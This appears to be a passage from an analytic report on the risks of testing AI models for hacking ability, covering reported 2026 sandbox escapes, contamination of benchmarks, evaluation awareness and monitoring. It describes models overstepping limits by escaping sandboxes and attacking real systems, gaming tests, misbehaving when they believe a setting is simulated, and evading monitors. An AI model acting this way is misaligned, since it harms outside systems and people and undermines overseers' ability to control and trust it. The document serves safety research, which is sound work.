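Here $b$ is the chance that the model acts outside its task during the evaluation, $v$ is the chance that it then reaches a real system before anyone stops it, and $M_t$ is the average loss if it does. A more skilful model is more likely to find a way out and can do more damage once out. It may also try harder to get out. OpenAI reports that its earlier models stopped when they hit the limits of a sandbox, whereas a newer one often kept looking for ways around them.

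The benefit of testing also grows with a model's hacking ability, because releasing a model with weak protections does more harm if the model is better at hacking. The choice therefore depends on whether the benefit or the risk of testing grows faster. The table uses assumed values for three generations of models, keeping $q\,d\,s\,r$ at 0.005 while the loss after release, $L$, rises tenfold with each generation, from 10 to 1,000. It leaves out false alarms.

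| Generation | $b$ | $v$ | $M_t$ | Harm the test does | Harm it prevents | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.05 | +0.05 |
| Second | 0.05 | 0.2 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | +0.4 |
| Third | 0.25 | 0.4 | 100 | 10 | 5 | −5 |

The harm that testing prevents rises tenfold with each generation, but the harm it does rises a hundredfold because all three of its parts increase. Testing is worth about eight times as much in the second generation as in the first. A tester going by that record would expect it to be worth even more in the third, but by then it does more harm than good. Nobody knows the real growth rates, but testing will eventually do more harm than good if the harm grows faster than the benefit and the test stays the same.

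AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models, and says "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced." OpenAI likewise says its controls reflected its understanding of the threat at the time. Anthropic has run cyber evaluations since February 2025, and its earliest known incident dates from January 2026. That gap would be expected if weaker models had been harmless in the same conditions, but a misconfiguration that appeared later would also explain it.

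Trying to measure a model's maximum ability adds to the danger. OpenAI let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow, and found that agents allowed to reason longer were more likely to probe the sandbox and join the others. Longer reasoning also makes the test better at showing what the model can do, so it can raise both $d$ and $H$.

A more capable model isn't always more dangerous to test, because training can lower $b$. Anthropic's research model was about as capable as Mythos 5 and stopped on its own, although later experiments suggest this was partly luck. Newer Claude models also did better in simulations of the Mythos 5 incident. It therefore makes sense to reconsider the trade-off whenever a new model arrives, since a yearly review could miss several generations.

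### Would release have been worse?

AISI argues that it exists to uncover this kind of behaviour, and that it is better to find it in a test than after wide release. Anthropic's experience partly supports this, since its other checks before release had not shown that Mythos 5 could behave so badly.

But ordinary customers would have used these models with the protections on. Anthropic found that the classifiers on its released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. OpenAI found that the software and instructions it uses for customers could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. Public release might therefore have exposed little of this behaviour. The argument is stronger for models that people use without such protections. Some of Anthropic's partners can use Mythos 5 without its cyber safeguards,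 and OpenAI expects openly available models to reach similar abilities soon.

Several of the failures were also ordinary. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. An internet connection left open by mistake is like a reactor valve left shut after a test, and a check before each run would address it in the same way. But the same mistake does more damage when the model being tested is better at hacking.

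Some commentators think the incidents sounded more alarming than they were. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, writes that "17,600 actions do not make a rogue AI" and distinguishes what the models did from what the surrounding system allowed. The security company Sophos concludes that nothing in Anthropic's first report changes the standard advice on defending a network. Commercial motives are another reason for caution, since OpenAI's first announcement both called the intrusion unprecedented and invited security teams to apply for access to its models.

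These are fair objections to the more dramatic interpretations, but they don't reduce $H$ by much. Under the rule, the damage to Hugging Face's servers counts whether the agents were rebelling or just cheating on a test. Hugging Face also discovered the intrusion independently, so OpenAI can't have invented it. The objections apply better to AISI's incident. The attempts there failed, and AISI urges caution because its own design choices partly enabled the behaviour.

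### How the testers responded

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious runs. It resumed them with stronger isolation and an automatic monitor that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked outside evaluators to work without internet access by default, to check before every evaluation that there is no access, and to confirm that each task has a solution. Evaluators should tell the model not to use the internet rather than tell it that it has no access, because the latter may be false.

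Evaluators should also test the sandbox itself. Anthropic recommends that the model first examine the configuration for weaknesses and then try to escape, ideally inside a second sandbox and under close supervision. This order puts the harmless check before the dangerous one. The two sandboxes aren't independent barriers, though, because a model that can find an unknown flaw in one is more likely to find one in the other.

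More problems came to light in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around restrictions on websites or submitted a sensitive form on a real site. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered these cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins, but *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company still cut live web access for its internal evaluations. *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's story, adds that access will stay off until Anthropic is confident that it can control its agents, one of which had sent a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police.

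OpenAI blocked ExploitGym, tightened its network controls and paused some training in August. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that these changes were not enough. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past the restrictions and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its safety case had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". (A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough.) Because that assumption was false, the argument failed, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October.

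OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published later that month, describes an offline environment and how the company uses its strongest models to look for ways out of it. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out protections for each stage from training to release, including no live internet access during training for the company's most advanced models. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes another system, which can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

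A fast stop helps only after somebody notices the problem, and in these incidents noticing it took much longer than stopping it. AISI took about three days, OpenAI took 11 days after the agents got back online in July, and Anthropic took about seven months to find its earliest incident. Live monitoring is therefore likely to prevent more harm than a faster off switch.

### What an offline test misses

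AISI allowed internet access because human attackers use it to look up published weaknesses, download tools and set up accounts on outside services. An agent without these resources may fail at a task it could complete in real life, and its developer may then release it with protections that are too weak. Testing offline therefore lowers the detection probability $d$ in the decision rule.

Testers can restore some of the realism by supplying a library of tools in advance or a stored copy of the web, which the training task that went wrong in September was meant to use. But a model can't create an account on a stored copy or get a reply to a message, and a simulated network contains only the weaknesses its designers put there or overlooked. OpenAI learned from the break-in at Hugging Face that its models could find new ways into a live system without seeing its source code. A sealed test might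 not have revealed this, but a company could agree to let testers attack a copy of its system, which would provide much of the same information without harming outsiders.

A developer can also allow for what the offline test misses by assuming that the model is somewhat more capable than its score indicates. This restores some of the lost protection, but it also delays or restricts more models that were already safe enough.

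### Test as before, test offline or release untested

The third generation in the earlier table shows how the options compare. Suppose $q$ is 0.05, $s$ is 0.25, $r$ is 0.5 and $L$ is 1,000, and the usual test detects 80 per cent of defects. Suppose also that running the test offline with live monitoring cuts the chance that an out-of-bounds act reaches a real system from 0.4 to 0.01, but lowers detection to 64 per cent.

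| Option | Expected loss after release | Harm done by the test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test as before | 7.5 | 10 | 17.5 |
| Test offline | 8.5 | 0.25 | 8.75 |
| Release untested | 12.5 | 0 | 12.5 |

Testing offline is clearly the best of the three options, and the test doesn't need to be very realistic. With these numbers, it would be worth doing even if it detected only 4 per cent of defects, because it does so little harm.

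The order of the other two options is much less certain. Testing as before comes out worse than releasing the model untested only because the table uses a high estimate of the damage from an escape. If that estimate were less than half as large, testing as before would come out better. The known damage from 2026 was serious for the companies affected but limited, while releasing a model that is strong at hacking with inadequate protections could do much more harm. The incidents therefore give good reason to think that it would have been better to run the same evaluations with working isolation and live monitoring, but they don't show that it would have been better to cancel them.

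Live internet tests may still be worth running. In the example, they are better than offline tests if monitoring stops at least 95 per cent of out-of-bounds acts before they reach a real system. Anthropic's rules for outside evaluators allow such tests, provided that the testers can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its permitted scope.

The value of these tests also depends on what the developer will do with the results. OpenAI never meant to release the research prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so testing it couldn't serve the usual purpose of designing protections for a public version. The results could still have guided how OpenAI's staff used the prototype or prepared for later models, but those benefits are smaller and less direct, so they justify less risk to other people's computers.

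## AI tests that lose accuracy with use

An AI test can become less accurate with use, whereas a diesel generator's starting test stays as accurate as before even as repeated starts wear out the generator. The AI test's questions leak into training data, developers train models until they pass it, and models learn to recognise it. These changes lower the detection probability $d$, so a pass becomes weaker evidence than it was.

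A test loses accuracy because of what people do after running it, such as publishing the questions, training on the results or letting records of the test into the next model's training data. Taking the test doesn't change the model, because its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) stay fixed while it answers. A developer who runs a test in private and ignores the result leaves the test almost as accurate as before, but gains nothing from running it.

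### Leaked questions

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for comparing models. Benchmark contamination occurs when some of this material enters a model's training data, much of which comes from the web, where benchmark answers often turn up. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes answers leaking through academic papers, blog posts and software discussions. BrowseComp tests how well a model finds obscure information online, so a model can find leaked answers during the test. In some cases, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

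*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) offers unusually direct evidence of contamination. The researchers studied four base models, which are trained to continue text but not yet to act as assistants. They gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers, although none of these were in the input. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it along with the reference answer. By that standard, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base had memorised 96 per cent of HumanEval, a programming benchmark, including a spelling mistake, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base had memorised 9 per cent.

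When the researchers marked every leaked question as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among the four models. The correction is harsh, since ERNIE might have solved some of those questions without having seen them. But the correction also misses any leaks that the model reproduced in different words.

Contamination usually has little effect on model rankings. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared 47 public models on original and reworded questions. The two rankings were almost identical, and no model moved more than three places. But these were older models, from around the time of Llama 3, and safety decisions usually depend on whether a score crosses a threshold, not on rank. Leaked test questions raised accuracy by about 19 percentage points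 in models that researchers had deliberately contaminated.

The effect on safety depends on what the test measures. An inflated score on a hacking test makes a model look more dangerous than it is. If the questions of a safety test leak, an unsafe model can pass by reciting the approved answers.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that hard questions are less likely to leak, because specialists write them and fewer copies circulate. They can still leak, though. ERNIE reproduced 35 per cent of one version of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

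### Training until the model passes

A developer can also spoil a test without using its questions, by training the model on similar ones. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeats an experiment that makes small changes to 89 familiar coding tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 75.8 per cent of the original tasks but 62.5 per cent of the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8 to 68.0 per cent. Some of the drop may be because the altered tasks are harder.

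Kimi also showed signs of exposure to hidden test material. On 9 of 63 tasks, its output included grading rules that appeared nowhere in its instructions, compared with one task for its predecessor. A model could infer some of these rules from general knowledge, such as the usual range of a soprano voice. But in an earlier audit by Schaeffer and Räuker, Kimi kept following a hidden rule even after the auditors changed the task to contradict it, which is hard to explain as a guess.

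Training a model to pass a safety test is riskier, because it may remove only the failures that the test detects. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) follows the model o3 through training. One test gives o3 a reason to falsify a log to avoid penalties. The model misbehaved in 95.2 per cent of runs late in the training meant to improve its abilities, and in 0.7 per cent by release, after safety training. The share of runs in which it reasoned about graders or oversight also fell, from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent. OpenAI can't yet tell whether o3 had learned to behave well for good reasons or had just stopped writing such reasoning down. In another test, which gives the model an impossible coding task, the share of runs with such reasoning barely changed, from 62.1 to 58.3 per cent.

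Training on known failures can still help if they resemble real use. After incidents in internal use, OpenAI built tests from a long-running model's failures and found that improving on those tests also made the model safer in real use.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's belief, right or wrong, that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured it by showing 12 models 413 records of tests and 333 records of real use, and asking which came from tests. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

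These scores measure what models can detect when asked. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit, since a model busy with a task may not consider whether it is being tested. The scores also depend on whose conversations the researchers use as examples of real use. All the models found Claude Opus 4.5's conversations more lifelike than the others.

Models also say, unprompted, that they are being tested. Li and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of such statements rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

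Models' awareness of being tested has already made some results unusable. Willison (2025) quotes the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, the developer's published account of the model and its tests. Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests because the model so often said it recognised them. The tests were many variations on just three stories, about blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime.

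A model may also recognise a test without saying so. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 during its audits. In 43 per cent of transcripts, awareness of being tested seemed to affect a choice the model made, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. But cheema complains that the system card gives little idea whether those choices became better or worse, so readers can't tell how far to discount the results.

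In another experiment, the effect varied between models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Adding one sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34 to 7 per cent, but cheating by the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

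Recognising a test doesn't always make a model look safer. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models behaved worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured made its behaviour much better if the description was right and much worse if it was wrong. A test that has lost accuracy with use can therefore raise false alarms as well as miss defects.

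### Models that explain away reality

A test that loses accuracy measures the model less well but doesn't change it. It would be more serious if testing made the model itself less safe, which would raise the chance of a defect, $q$. The best evidence on this comes from Anthropic's assessment of its 2026 incidents, in which models that had been told they were in a simulation tended to discount evidence that they were not.

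The bias was strongest in Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package. Anthropic showed each piece of evidence separately to fresh copies of the model, which classified 79 per cent of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified only 1 per cent as real. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but in context it interpreted most of it as part of the simulation.

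Anthropic then ran resampling experiments, in which researchers return to one point in the record, edit what the model has just seen and let it continue many times. When they added stronger signs that the situation was real, just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, the share of runs in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent. It kept acting outside its sandbox in about 45 per cent of runs, with or without the stronger signs. Only an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated place to upload the package in 22 per cent of runs.

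Reminders about the limits of the task soon lost much of their effect. Mythos 5 stopped in 90 per cent of runs when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 per cent when three of its own turns had followed the reminder.

The other models had different weaknesses. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated the attack as permitted, so not every incident came from mistaking reality for a simulation. More evidence that the company was real made little difference, but a banner denying access cut the share of runs in which the model touched the system from 69 to 23 per cent.

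Anthropic built a simulated hacking exercise to study the behaviour in more models. The exercise could be solved only by going outside the permitted limits. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of 150 runs. Two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31 and 33 per cent of runs. In every harmful run, the model had expressed the belief that either the whole environment or the people in it were fake.

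Anthropic cautions that the replication is a simulation, so a model that concluded it was in one was right. The automated auditor running the exercise also tries to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raises the rates. The large gap between Mythos 5 and the later models is more informative than any of the three percentages, none of which predicts how often a model would do harm in ordinary use.

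### Do staged tests teach models that everything is staged?

Frequent staged tests may teach models to treat real situations as staged, but no published experiment has tested this directly. Anthropic suggests that training may have a similar effect. Many of its training exercises are simulations, so its models may assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. But Anthropic found no single cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning.

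In about 0.025 per cent of its training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that the setting was simulated. In one case it paid with a colleague's credit card, reasoning that it was in a "sandbox anyway". Most recent models made this excuse less often.

Other evidence counts against a simple link. The excuse became less common as Mythos 5's training went on. Late in training, on the tasks where it was most common, Opus 5 used it slightly more often than Mythos 5 (0.21 against 0.14 per cent), yet Opus 5 did much better in the replication. Anthropic also trained a version of Mythos 5 on more exercises that reward a model for respecting boundaries. These were staged too, but the model's average score for biased reasoning fell from 5.2 to 2.8 on a ten-point scale where lower is better. The released version scored 4.1. So the behaviour that staged exercises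 reward seems to matter more than the number of exercises.

OpenAI's study of o3 suggests that running fewer safety tests might do little to keep them accurate. The share of safety tests in which o3 wrote that it was being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during training that included no safety exercises. A model can apparently learn to look for signs that it is being graded from ordinary training on scored tasks.

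Ivanov, a researcher who builds realistic tests, thinks it is an acceptable by-product if models suspect a test during real use, as long as they can't tell tests from real use. That is reasonable if suspicion makes a model more careful, as it seems to with Fable 5.2. It is much less reassuring for a model like Mythos 5, which used its belief that nothing was real as a reason to go ahead.

### What a test is worth in reserve

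A simple model shows why it can pay to save a test. Suppose that a new test detects 90 per cent of defects and keeps 97 per cent of its detection probability each time a developer uses it. After $n$ uses, the detection probability is

$$d_n = 0.9 \times 0.97^n$$

After 20 uses it is about 0.49. The 3 per cent loss is an assumption, because nobody has measured the real rate. The real decline is also likely to be uneven, with a sudden drop when someone publishes the questions.

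A developer who doesn't notice that a test has lost accuracy will trust it too much. If a model has a 10 per cent chance of a defect and the test raises no false alarms, a pass when the test is new lowers that chance to 1.1 per cent. After 20 uses, a pass lowers it only to 5.4 per cent, about five times the chance the developer assumes.

Suppose the developer plans 20 minor updates followed by one major release. A perfect test would prevent 1 unit of expected harm at each update and 100 units at the major release. The developer could use the test every time, save it for the major release, or split it in half and keep one half in reserve. Each half has fewer questions, so the table assumes it starts with a detection probability of 0.8.

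| Plan | Harm prevented at the updates | Harm prevented at the major release | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test every release | 13.7 | 48.9 | 62.6 |
| Save the test for the major release | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Split the test and reserve half | 12.2 | 80 | 92.2 |

Each use of the test reduces the harm it can prevent later by 3 per cent. Saving the test for the major release is therefore better than also using it on every update if the major release has more than about 33 times as much at stake as an update (1/0.03). If it had only ten times as much at stake, testing every release would prevent about twice as much harm as waiting.

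Splitting the test works only if using one half doesn't make the other less accurate. If each use of the routine half also reduced the reserved half's accuracy by 1 per cent, perhaps because both have the same recognisable style, the total would fall to 77.6. It would then be better to save the whole test.

Saving the test for the major release also leaves defects in the updates undetected, which adds 13.7 units of expected harm in the example. The harm is greater if updates inherit defects from one another. If the first update has a defect that would last through all 20, testing that update would prevent 18 units of expected harm and add only 2.7 at the major release. The developer should therefore test the first update and then save the test for the major release.

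Mythos 5 shows how serious an undetected defect can be. Before releasing it, Anthropic had never run a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and could not be solved within the exercise's limits. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic explains that it later raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because the incidents had left it less certain.

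The same investigation shows the value of a fresh test. Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely before the incidents, so the low scores of Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on its new test can't come from training to pass it. The company has since made its replication scenarios a routine part of pre-release testing, so good results on them will gradually mean less. It has also published the full transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, which helps other researchers but may end up in the training data of future models.

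### Ways to keep tests accurate

Keeping questions private slows leaks, but Kimi had information about hidden grading rules, which suggests that private material can still get out. Outsiders also can't check the quality of questions they can't see, and secrecy doesn't stop the test's owner from training against the results.

Tests built from new scenarios lose less accuracy because no model has encountered those scenarios before. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a way to keep producing them. Researchers take recent real conversations, remove identifying details and have the new model continue them. Privacy is the main limit, and OpenAI concedes that outside evaluators generally can't use such data. The conversations also keep traces of the older model that wrote the original replies. Even when Li and colleagues replaced up to nine messages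 at the end of real conversations, the older model's style still affected how much the conversations seemed like tests.

Checking that a scenario is realistic enough is also hard. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* points out that the check requires data on how the model behaves in real use, which developers don't have before release.

Another proposal is to keep models from learning about tests by filtering descriptions of specific tests and oversight methods out of training data (Cam 2026, *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*). Cam says the case for this relies heavily on intuition and conceptual arguments, and that experiments are under way.

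Studying a model's internal activity can reveal suspicions that it doesn't express. Anthropic used a tool that translates this activity into plain language. Mythos 5 referred to its environment as simulated in 234 steps, and in 44 of those the tool found signs that the model took it to be real. But the tool can make things up, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

Researchers can also suppress a model's internal signals of test awareness and see whether it behaves worse, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. Suppression may also make the model less capable, which would make the result harder to interpret. Participants in a discussion on *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* consider controlling for this by making random internal changes that reduce performance by the same amount. One of them notes that Anthropic did not rerun all its safety tests with the signals suppressed.

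Monitoring a model's written reasoning or internal signals can also become less accurate with use. OpenAI warns that training a model against these measurements may make it better at avoiding detection. Developers therefore have the same reason to keep some of these measurements out of training as they do to hold back some of their tests.
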